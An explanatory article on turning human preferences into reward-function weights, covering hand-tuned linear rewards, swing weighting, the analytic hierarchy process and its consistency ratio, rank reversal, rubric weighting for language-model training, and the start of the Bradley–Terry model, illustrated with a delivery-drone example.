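# Turning human preferences into reward weights: elicitation methods and the validity of pairwise comparisons

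## What a preference weight is and why people are asked for it

Preference elicitation means asking people what they value and turning their answers into numbers. Decision analysts use it to advise on choices with several competing aims, such as where to build a road or which patient should receive a donated kidney. Designers of artificial agents have adopted these methods because an agent that learns from rewards needs a number for every outcome it can bring about. Few people can state such numbers directly, but most can say which of two outcomes is better. A preference weight, which an analyst works out from these answers, is the amount that one unit of an attribute (a minute of delay, a life saved) adds to or subtracts from the value of an outcome.

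### Agents, returns and linear rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, the state changes, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. Designers often add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many problems come from forgetting that training maximizes this total rather than the reward at any single moment.

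Most reward functions that people write by hand are linear. The designer lists the attributes x₁ to xₙ that matter, gives each a weight, and adds up:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The formula assumes that attributes always trade off against each other at the same rate, which is sometimes wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes two ride services. One always drops the passenger off halfway to the destination. The other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A weight on the share of the route covered gives both services the same expected score, though the researchers would much rather use the second.

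*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model, rather than a person, writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tune the weights.

### Setting the weights by hand

Someone has to choose the coefficients, usually by guessing, training the system, checking the result and guessing again. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had started with a linear function and adjusted it by trial and error.

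The results vary enormously. *ME* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), which proposes replacing hand-set values with scientific models of each domain, cites the review for collision penalties between -10 and -1000. The formulas in the review's appendix vary much more. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for every metre of progress and puts a weight of -0.00002 on collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1. A total wreck therefore cancels the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres. Another subtracts 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 metres per second would carry a penalty of 100,500.

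Penalties from different reward functions are not really comparable, since each function also rewards speed or progress differently. Knox and colleagues therefore compared the returns for two whole trajectories, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten functions allowed the calculation, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return, though one of the seven came from a racing game, where road safety is irrelevant. For the remaining two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected return. The rates were one crash per 1.02 kilometres and one per 0.11 kilometres, both far worse than their estimate for a drunk 16-year-old. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing vehicle safety standards contain no definition of safety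 that fits a reward function, so designers can't look up the right penalty there either.

Reward design can go wrong even in tasks much simpler than driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning on a task in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the goal is to spend as many time steps as possible not hungry. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Rewarding the goal directly, with 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, would have worked.

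The experts tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions each, yet 53% of all participants ended with one that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under their numbers was not the best policy for the goal. Rigley and colleagues report the 4.1 as the number of attempts it took to design an effective reward for a 4×4 grid, which overstates the participants' success and overlooks that 12 of the 30 worked on a 6×6 grid. Many of the rewards failed only for some placements of food and water. With the two in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards were right, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

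*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had described this pattern in general terms. Designers check a reward against the situations they have in mind, and the agent later encounters situations they didn't consider. The paper suggested treating a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context where the designer wrote it.

Trial and error also has the problem of tuning the weights to the learning algorithm as well as to the task. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the versions again. The correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.07. A designer who chooses weights because training went well has therefore learned little about whether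 the weights are right.

Comparisons made by a person can help with tuning weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips with a domain expert's choice in each pair, along with the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Six of the 11 also saw a single score, from -1 to 1, for how far their weights agreed with the expert's choices. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights touched down on the pad in 63% of landings, against 20% for the other five. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain (the standard errors are 18 and 20 points). Tuning was laborious for both groups, with participants changing their weights 44 times on average with the score and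 50 times without it. This labour makes it attractive to compute the weights directly from people's choices instead.

### Units and ranges: the delivery drone

A small example shows what such a computation has to deal with. A drone carries medical supplies across a game reserve. Its designer charges it 0.2 points for each minute it arrives late and 1.0 point for each animal it disturbs:

R = -0.2 × (minutes late) - 1.0 × (animals disturbed)

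The direct route gets the drone there 5 minutes late and disturbs four animals, for a total of -5. A detour makes it 15 minutes late and disturbs one animal, for a total of -4, so the drone takes the detour. Under these two weights, disturbing one animal counts as much as five minutes of delay.

Now suppose the designer records delay in hours instead of minutes. The delay weight must become 12 to keep the totals the same. The detour still scores -4 and the direct route -5, so the drone flies the same route. But the delay weight is now twelve times the wildlife weight, whereas in minutes the wildlife weight was five times the delay weight. Anyone who judges importance by the weights would therefore reach the opposite conclusion. We can only say whether delay or wildlife matters more once someone specifies how much delay and how many animals.

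Ranges matter for the same reason. If flights over this reserve run between 0 and 30 minutes late and disturb between zero and three animals, going from the worst delay to the best is worth 6 points and going from the worst disturbance to the best is worth 3, so delay matters more. Over a reserve with large herds and short routes, where delays stay under 5 minutes but a flight can disturb 20 animals, the same two weights make delay worth 1 point and wildlife 20. A person who calls wildlife "more important" there and "less important" here has not changed their preferences.

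Knox and colleagues suspect that designers rely on trial and error partly because they have no principled way to weigh attributes measured in different units. They suggest converting everything to money, and point out that the US Department of Transportation already does this for risks of death, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But for outcomes that nobody buys or sells, the designer would probably still have to ask people what they would pay.

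### What kind of number a weight is

Measurement theory classifies numbers by how they can be changed without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) credits the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens with this scheme and illustrates it with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a sound conclusion should hold in either unit.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of its values. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, gives the example of survey answers, where nobody knows whether the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the step from "neutral" to "agree". An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* shows why it is a mistake to call 90°F twice as warm as 45°F, since the same temperatures in Celsius are 32.2°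 and 7.2°, a ratio of more than four. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in any unit.

An agent that faces uncertainty needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can either take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some other amount. Gambling is the right choice if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. A person would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases (win, safe, lose), so the agent cannot work out what to do from the ranking alone.

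Some changes to a reward function, however, make no difference to behaviour. The simplest is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls positive linear scaling. If the drone's penalties are scaled up to 2 points per minute and 10 per animal, it will fly as before. Multiplying only one of the weights can change its behaviour, because that changes the exchange rate between minutes and animals.

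Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Otherwise longer trajectories collect the constant more often, so the choice of zero on the reward scale can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues take a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to the reward at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Similarly, a bonus of 0.5 for every minute in the air would outweigh the drone's 0.2 penalty for lateness, and its best policy would be never to land.

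A less obvious change that preserves the best policies is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to each final state. Over a complete trajectory, the extra terms cancel except for -Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route from that start. Without discounting, the designer could add 0.1 to the reward for each kilometre the drone moves closer to the patient and subtract 0.1 for each kilometre it moves away, and the ranking of routes would not change. Two quite different reward functions can therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

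### Ways of asking

Analysts have several ways to get weights out of people. In the table, each one appears as it might for the drone.

| Method | Question | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | "From 0 to 10, how important is punctuality? And wildlife?" | A score for each attribute, without units or ranges |
| Swing weighting | "The drone is 30 minutes late and has disturbed three animals. Which would you bring down to zero first? If that is worth 100, what is the other worth?" | The value of each attribute's full range |
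| Importance judgment | "How many times more important is wildlife than punctuality?" | A ratio, usually without ranges; the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from a table of these |
| Choice between outcomes | "15 minutes late and one animal, or 5 minutes late and four animals?" | A limit on the exchange rate; the Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into scores |
| Choice between trajectories | "Here are clips of two flights. Which was better?" | A judgment of everything visible in the clip |

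Swing weighting accounts for ranges explicitly. A respondent who shares the designer's values will rate delay 100 and wildlife 50, because the full swings are worth 6 points and 3 points. The analyst divides each rating by its range and gets 3.33 per minute and 16.7 per animal, which is again five minutes per animal. Direct ratings and importance judgments can't be converted this way. If someone says that wildlife is twice as important, the analyst has to guess what amounts they had in mind.

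When people choose between outcomes, the amounts are in the question, but each answer provides little information. If someone picks the detour, sparing three animals is worth more to them than ten minutes, so one animal is worth more than 3.33 minutes. Narrowing the estimate to five minutes takes further questions. Choices between trajectories require even less of respondents, who don't need to know which attributes the designer has listed. They may therefore react to something that isn't on the list, such as noise or a hard landing, and fitting the weights will attribute that reaction to whichever listed attribute happened to accompany it.

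### Reliability, consistency and validity

Answers to any of these questions can go wrong in three separate ways, and the tests for them differ.

Reliability is the degree to which the same person gives the same answer when asked again. If a ranger picks the detour on Monday and the direct route on Friday, with nothing new learned in between, the only pair of weights that fits both answers is the one that makes the routes exactly equal. Researchers more often report a related quantity, agreement between different people, because it needs no second session. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 for how natural the movement looked.

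A person's answers are internally consistent if they don't contradict one another. Suppose the ranger judges wildlife twice as important as delay, delay three times as important as noise, and wildlife four times as important as noise. The first two judgments imply that wildlife is six times as important as noise, which contradicts the third. The ranger might give the same three answers a month later, so answers can be reliable and still be inconsistent.

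Validity is the degree to which an answer measures what the analyst takes it to measure. Answers can be steady and free of contradiction without being valid. In the grid experiment, 83% of the experts whom Booth and colleagues observed chose their numbers by asking themselves how good or bad each state was. One expert gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, -1 to the worst, being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. These numbers rank the states in a sensible order, but the algorithm adds them up, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink until time runs out, collecting 0.3 a step. The expert had rated how good each state was, but the algorithm used each rating as the amount a step in that state should add to the total.

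Repeating the question would not have exposed that mistake. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the answers, such as what the person does when the choice is real, or what they think of the behaviour their numbers produce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the score can mislead a designer if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

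## Weights from judgments of importance: the analytic hierarchy process and its consistency ratio

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is one of the most widely used ways of turning importance judgments into weights, with applications from public policy to healthcare. The mathematician Thomas Saaty laid out its theory in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977), which showed how to get weights from a table in which a person compares attributes two at a time. The same calculation gives a score for how far the comparisons contradict one another. Analysts often use this score, the consistency ratio, to decide whether a person's answers are good enough to keep, although it doesn't measure whether the answers are valid.

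### The table of judgments

For each pair of attributes, the respondent says which one matters more and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 9. In Saaty's wording, 1 stands for equal importance, 3 for weak importance of one over the other, 5 for essential or strong importance, 7 for demonstrated importance and 9 for absolute importance. The even numbers are for compromises between these levels. Saaty stopped at 9 because psychological experiments suggested that people get confused when they compare more than seven things at once, give or take two.

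Suppose the ranger who oversees the delivery drone compares wildlife, punctuality and noise. The ranger gives wildlife a 3 over punctuality and a 5 over noise, and gives punctuality a 3 over noise.

| | Wildlife | Punctuality | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wildlife** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Punctuality** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Noise** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The ranger supplies only the three numbers above the diagonal. The analyst puts 1 on the diagonal and fills in the cells below it with reciprocals, assuming that if wildlife is three times as important as punctuality, punctuality is a third as important as wildlife. Such a table is called a reciprocal matrix. Filling it in for n attributes requires n(n - 1)/2 questions, or 45 for ten attributes.

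### From the table to the weights

If the ranger had exact weights in mind and reported their ratios perfectly, the entry in row i and column j would be wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying this entry by wⱼ gives wᵢ, so summing these products across the row's n entries gives nwᵢ. The same holds for every row, so Aw = nw.

Real answers rarely fit that equation. Saaty instead looked for weights that satisfy Aw = λw for some other number λ, and took the largest such λ, written λmax. The corresponding weights are the principal eigenvector of the matrix. Perron's theorem guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one such set of positive weights that sum to 1.

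The ranger's weights are 0.637 for wildlife, 0.258 for punctuality and 0.105 for noise. Multiplying the first row by these weights gives 1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105 = 1.936, which is 3.039 times the wildlife weight. The other two rows give the same multiple apart from rounding, which confirms the weights and means λmax is about 3.039.

These weights are a compromise between inconsistent answers. The ranger's first and third answers together imply that wildlife is nine times as important as noise, but the ranger said five. With these weights, that ratio is 6.1, and the other two ratios fall from 3 to about 2.5 each.

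### The consistency ratio and its threshold

λmax equals n if the judgments fit together perfectly and is larger if they don't. To see why, divide each judgment by the ratio of the fitted weights and call the result ε. Each pair of attributes contributes ε + 1/ε to the total, which is 2 when ε is 1 and more than 2 otherwise. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

CI = (λmax - n)/(n - 1)

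For the ranger this is 0.039/2, or about 0.019. To judge whether an index is small, we can compare it with what careless answers would produce. Saaty estimated this by filling in 50 tables of each size at random and averaging their indices. Dividing a person's index by this average, called the random index, gives the consistency ratio. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) takes the usual random index for three attributes, 0.58, from Saaty's 1980 book. This gives the ranger a ratio of 0.03. Using the 0.416 from Saaty's 1977 sample would give 0.05.

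By convention, analysts accept ratios up to 0.1. The threshold comes from a passing remark in the 1977 article, which gives roughly 0.1 as an example of a suitably small ratio. Saaty did not derive it from how often people make mistakes or from how much a given inconsistency distorts the weights. The article also gives a rougher test, under which an index above 2 may indicate inconsistency. A typical random table would pass this test, since the average index of random tables on the 1 to 9 scale never exceeded 1.5.

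With three attributes, a consistency ratio of 0.1 allows the direct judgment of the first against the third to differ from the product of the other two judgments by a factor of about 2.8. The judgments of 2, 3 and 4 in the earlier example are contradictory, because the first two imply 6 rather than 4, yet their ratio is only 0.016.

### What the ratio catches and what it misses

Four sets of answers show how the consistency ratio varies. Each set lists the judgments in the order wildlife over punctuality, wildlife over noise, and punctuality over noise.

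| Respondent | Judgments | Weights | λmax | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranger | 3, 5, 3 | 0.637, 0.258, 0.105 | 3.039 | 0.03 |
| Someone whose answers form a cycle | 3, 1/3, 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 4.333 | 1.15 |
| Someone who misread the question | 3, 9, 3 | 0.692, 0.231, 0.077 | 3.000 | 0 |
| The ranger, using the scale backwards | 1/3, 1/5, 1/3 | 0.105, 0.258, 0.637 | 3.039 | 0.03 |

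The second respondent puts wildlife above punctuality, punctuality above noise, and noise above wildlife. The consistency ratio is worse than the average for random answers, so the check detects the inconsistency. Without it, an analyst would see equal weights and might conclude that this person cares equally about all three.

The third respondent thought the question was how often each problem comes up on a typical flight. The answers are about frequency rather than importance, but they are perfectly consistent (3 × 3 = 9), so the consistency ratio is 0. The ranger understood the question but had a worse ratio.

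The fourth case is worse because the weights are the exact reverse of what the ranger believes. Replacing every judgment with its reciprocal leaves λmax unchanged for a table of any size, so no threshold on the consistency ratio can detect a respondent who reads the scale backwards.

People can also exaggerate or understate consistently. Saaty proved that if every judgment is the true ratio raised to the same power, the table stays perfectly consistent and the weights are the true weights raised to that power. The answers 3, 9 and 3 could come from someone whose true ratios are about 1.7, 3 and 1.7, or 9, 81 and 9. Psychologists had found powers from 0.3 for loudness to 4 for electric shocks. Saaty expected a power of 1 when people judge from knowledge rather than from their senses, but it is not obvious that a judgment of importance is either kind.

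Conversely, a careful respondent can fail the consistency check because the scale stops at 9. If wildlife is five times as important as punctuality, and punctuality is five times as important as noise, then wildlife should be rated 25 against noise. A respondent who gives the closest available answers, 5, 5 and 9, has a consistency ratio of 0.101, just over the threshold.

Saaty wrote that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, and that consistent judgments can still correspond poorly to reality.

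### Tests against known answers

Saaty's evidence for validity came from questions with known answers. In one example, six cities were compared in pairs to judge which was farther from Philadelphia and by how much. The judgments had a consistency ratio of 0.08, and the resulting weights gave Tokyo 0.397 of the total distance and Cairo 0.263. The true shares were 0.361 and 0.278.

*Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) describes a similar exercise in which an audience of about 30 people compared how much of seven drinks Americans consume. The consistency ratio was 0.022, and the weights were close to the official statistics: 0.327 for water against 0.330, and 0.177 for coffee against 0.180. Only wine had a large relative error, at 0.019 against 0.010. The scale probably contributed to that error, since Americans drank 33 times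 as much water as wine and the highest possible answer was 9.

These examples show that people can estimate physical quantities this way, and that the eigenvector calculation does not distort the estimates. Their implications for values are much less clear. Two distances have a true ratio regardless of anyone's judgment, while the importance of wildlife relative to punctuality depends on how much of each is involved. *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Holder, 1990) criticized this reliance on physical laws for validation. Saaty and colleagues also acknowledge that validation is much harder when the judgments depend on feelings alone.

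### The verbal scale

Respondents often answer in words, and the analyst converts "weak importance" to 3 and "strong importance" to 5, but the words don't determine those numbers. If "weak" meant 2 and "strong" meant 3, the ranger's answers would give weights of 0.540, 0.297 and 0.163, and wildlife would count 1.8 times as much as punctuality instead of 2.5 times. Holder suggested a multiplicative scale, in which each grade is a fixed multiple of the one below.

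Saaty and colleagues reply that the critics proposed new scales without showing that they work better, whereas Saaty had compared the 1 to 9 scale with 25 others. The comparison used five applications, at least three of them with known answers, and the 1 to 9 scale was the most accurate overall. This is reasonable evidence that the scale works for estimating distances or wealth. Saaty also reported that the most accurate scale did not always have the best consistency, and that a good judge does well on any scale, including direct estimation. Both findings count against using the consistency ratio as a proxy for accuracy.

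### Rank reversal

AHP also scores the available options. The respondent compares the options under each attribute, and the analyst turns each table of comparisons into scores that sum to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores, weighted by the importance of each attribute. This last step led to the longest-running dispute about the method.

Suppose the drone has two possible routes, and wildlife and punctuality each have a weight of 0.5. Route A is four times as good as route B for punctuality, and B is three times as good as A for wildlife, so A ranks first overall. Then a third route becomes available, identical to A on both criteria.

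| Options | Route | Wildlife score | Punctuality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| | B | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.475 |
| A, B and a copy of A | A | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.322 |
| | B | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.356 |

B now wins, although no judgment has changed. The scores under each attribute must still sum to 1, so adding the copy lowers the other options' scores, and lowers them most where A is strong. A's punctuality score falls by almost half, while B's wildlife score falls by only a fifth. Belton and Gear published a reversal of this kind in 1983, with three criteria and three options.

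Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the rankings that AHP produces arbitrary and attributed this to the assumption that respondents can weight the criteria without reference to the options. In the example, adding the third route raises the total performance on wildlife from 4 (3 for B and 1 for A) to 5, and on punctuality from 5 to 9. A weight of 0.5 on each criterion still means half the credit for its total performance. Because the two totals grow by different proportions, the exchange rate between wildlife and punctuality changes even though the weights don't.

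Saaty and colleagues argue first that reversals are sometimes right. A woman who slightly prefers one of two hats in a shop may switch to the other when the clerk finds a second copy of her favourite, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Her choice is sensible, but it shows that she cares about uniqueness, which an analyst could list as an attribute. The example gives no reason for a drone to change its route because an identical route exists.

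Saaty and colleagues' second reply is to change the calculation. In their ideal mode, the analyst divides each score by the best score under that attribute instead of by the sum. Route A then gets 0.667 and B gets 0.625, with or without the copy. Rescaling everything to a new route twice as punctual as A would still cause a reversal, so they rescale only once, to the first set of options, and let later scores exceed 1. This preserves the ranking but makes the exchange rate depend on which options came first.

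A third repair keeps the scores and corrects the weights. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, avoid reversals by linking the weights to the normalization. In the drone example, this would lower the wildlife weight from 0.5 to 0.41 when the copy is added, and A would again win by the same proportion as before.

A reward function scores each outcome separately, so adding a route cannot change another route's reward. Designers who take only the attribute weights from AHP will therefore never see a rank reversal. But they still have the problem that causes it, because they must decide what amount of each attribute a weight refers to.

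### Importance without ranges

The AHP question doesn't specify amounts, but weights mean little without units and ranges. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that in all weighted-average methods, including AHP, changing the scales used to score the options can change their ranking even if the weights stay the same.

Changing the range of a scale can reverse the drone's choice even when the ranger has answered no new questions. Suppose the designer scores disturbance from 0 to 20 animals and delay from 0 to 30 minutes. With the ranger's weights, the detour (15 minutes late, disturbing one animal) loses 0.161 points and the direct route (5 minutes late, disturbing four) loses 0.170, so the drone takes the detour. If the designer decides that 20 minutes is a more realistic worst case for delay, the losses become 0.225 and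 0.192, and the drone flies over the herd.

Multi-attribute utility theory, the rival school, treats weights as mere scaling constants. Saaty and colleagues object that a weight should represent importance. But when criteria are measured in the same unit, such as purchase price and running costs in dollars, they say the weights must follow from the measurements. Each criterion's weight is the sum of the options' measurements under it, divided by the sum under all the criteria. If the drones on offer cost a total of $60,000 to buy and $20,000 to run, the weights have to be 0.75 and 0.25, and adding another drone with high running costs would change them. This largely concedes Dyer's point, because where anyone can check the answer, the right weights depend on the options, and a respondent who states importance in the abstract cannot know them.

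Dyer's remedy was to combine AHP with multi-attribute utility theory. An analyst can get most of the benefit by stating in the question how much each attribute would change, as swing weighting does.

### When the weights overrule an answer

The eigenvector can reverse a respondent's direct judgment, even in a table that passes the consistency test. Suppose someone compares five attributes and judges the first to be twice as important as the second and three times as important as each of the other three. They judge the second to be six times as important as each of those three, and those three to be equal. The consistency ratio is about 0.055, well within the limit, but the second attribute gets a higher weight (0.392) than the first (0.360).

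Bana e Costa and Vansnick argued in 2008 that a method should preserve both the order of a person's preferences and the order of those preferences' strengths. Saaty and colleagues respond that this condition uses only direct comparisons, while the eigenvector also uses indirect ones, and that six times against three is indirect evidence in favour of the second attribute. They describe the mathematics fairly. But the respondent should decide whether the indirect evidence outweighs the direct comparison, and the consistency ratio does not indicate when the analyst should ask.

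### Revising answers until they pass

When a table fails the consistency check, the usual advice is to show the respondent the judgments that fit worst and ask for new ones. This can correct slips, but it can also teach respondents to produce numbers that multiply correctly. Saaty warned that improving consistency does not bring an answer closer to the real solution and only makes the judgments look less random.

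In a small experiment, Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, had graduate students judge options in pairs and found that removing the intransitivities did not represent their preferences better. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 students compared cars, and an algorithm corrected their judgments automatically. Most of the students said that the corrected ranking was no improvement. The result is evidence against automatic repair, but it is less informative about revision by the respondents themselves, who might have changed different answers.

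A table can be discarded instead of revised, but this can lose much of the data. Han and colleagues asked ten pairs of law students, after extensive training by an expert, to choose criteria for legal questions and compare their importance. Each pair worked on two sets of questions, giving 20 sets of annotations, and the researchers removed 12 of them for invalid or inconsistent criteria. The remaining eight are more coherent, but this kind of filter keeps people who are good at the arithmetic of ratios, whose priorities may differ from those of the others.

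### Fewer questions: the best-worst method

Jafar Rezaei proposed the best-worst method in 2015 to collect the same kind of judgments with fewer comparisons. The respondent picks the most and least important attributes. They then rate how much more important the most important attribute is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the least important one, again usually on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimization program finds the weights whose ratios come closest to these answers.

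This takes 2n - 3 comparisons, or 17 for ten attributes instead of AHP's 45. Respondents probably also find it easier to stay consistent because every question involves one of two fixed attributes. But they still judge importance in the abstract, so the problems with ranges and with the 1 to 9 scale remain.

### Rubric weights for training language models

Developers have recently begun using importance judgments to train language models. Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a report, have no single correct answer that a program can check, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to a particular request. A second model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the response's score is the weighted sum of the marks. When developers train on this score, it is a linear reward function with the criteria as its attributes.

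Most rubric systems weight all criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the capital of France where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores the correct one. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a response can earn credit for the same thing several times. Yang, Pan and colleagues derive the weights with an adapted version of AHP.

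In their method, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 makes the importance judgments instead of people. The model is given the request and the full rubric, and chooses which of two criteria should carry more weight, or answers that neither should. Its instructions forbid guessing at human preferences. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, because language models tend to favour an option for its position. If both answers favour the same criterion, that criterion gets a fixed ratio over the other. Otherwise the two count as equal. The principal eigenvector of the resulting table gives the weights.

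If the consistency ratio is above a threshold, the model is given all its earlier judgments and reasons and judges every pair again. The new table replaces the old one only if its ratio is lower. This revision happens at most once.

Using a fixed ratio in place of the 1 to 9 scale removes the arbitrary grades but changes what the consistency ratio measures. If the fixed ratio is 3 and the model ranks three criteria in a clear order, all three judgments are 3, although consistency would require the first criterion to be rated 9 times as important as the third. The consistency ratio is then 0.117, which exceeds Saaty's threshold even though the ranking contains no contradiction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this effect, prove that the eigenvector still preserves the order of such judgments, and use the ratio only as a relative measure. A model that answered "neither" for every pair would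 get equal weights and a consistency ratio of 0, the best possible score.

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks of response pairs, with the better response in each pair labeled. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the better response scored higher, with ties counting as half. "Direct" means that GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights at once.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct | Pairwise, no revision | Pairwise with revision |
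|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.762 |

The full method beats equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and also beats every other weighting method that Yang and colleagues tried, sometimes narrowly. On ResearchQA, the second-best method scored 0.610 without any importance judgments, by giving less weight to criteria that tend to be met together. Yang and colleagues picked the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, so margins of a few thousandths may reflect tuning. The larger advantage over equal weights is more reliable because it held for every fixed ratio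 of 2 or more that they tried and when four other models made the judgments.

The consistency step raises accuracy on Chat-Hard from 0.804 to 0.818, and without it the method does no better there than equal weights. On JudgeBench it changes nothing. The reason for the Chat-Hard gain is uncertain, because the revision round also lets the model reconsider each pair with more information than it had the first time. A revision round that ignored the consistency ratio would separate the two effects, but the ablation does not include one.

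What the labels measure also matters. In JudgeBench they reflect whether a response is factually and logically correct, and in Precise-IF they reflect whether it follows exact instructions. A criterion that the request makes essential should count for more on those two benchmarks. The ResearchQA labels are people's preferences between answers to scholarly questions. All the methods do worst on that benchmark, where equal weights score 0.583, the full method scores 0.612, and guessing would score 0.5.

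Yang and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train three small models from the Qwen family on requests from real chatbot users. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat reference answers, the results after correcting for length were:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
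| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

Across three benchmarks and three models, the pairwise weights gave the best result on 14 of 15 measures. On the remaining measure, the best result came from asking GPT-4.1 directly for weights several times and averaging its answers. This method came close to the pairwise weights on some of the other measures, with 22.7% for the smallest model on AlpacaEval. Much of the gain over equal weights therefore comes from using any sensible weights.

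GPT-4.1 both decided which criteria mattered and judged the trained models on all three benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4.1's preferences rather than better answers. Measuring how much would require human judges.

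## Weights from choices between outcomes: the Bradley–Terry model and adaptive questioning

Unlike an importance judgment, a choice between two described outcomes involves definite amounts, but the answer contains no number. Analysts can derive weights from such answers either by measuring how often people choose each outcome or by repeatedly changing the question until the answers leave little uncertainty about the weights.

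### From Thurstone to Luce

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an item makes a different impression each time someone considers it. In his model, these impressions follow a bell curve around a fixed average, and a person comparing two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The person's choice varies more often when the averages are close together, so the frequency of each choice shows how far apart they are. Thurstone used this model to build scales for things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes.

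In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance of choosing one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of being chosen over an item of strength 1. An item's score is the logarithm of its strength, so the log odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference between their scores, much as in chess ratings.

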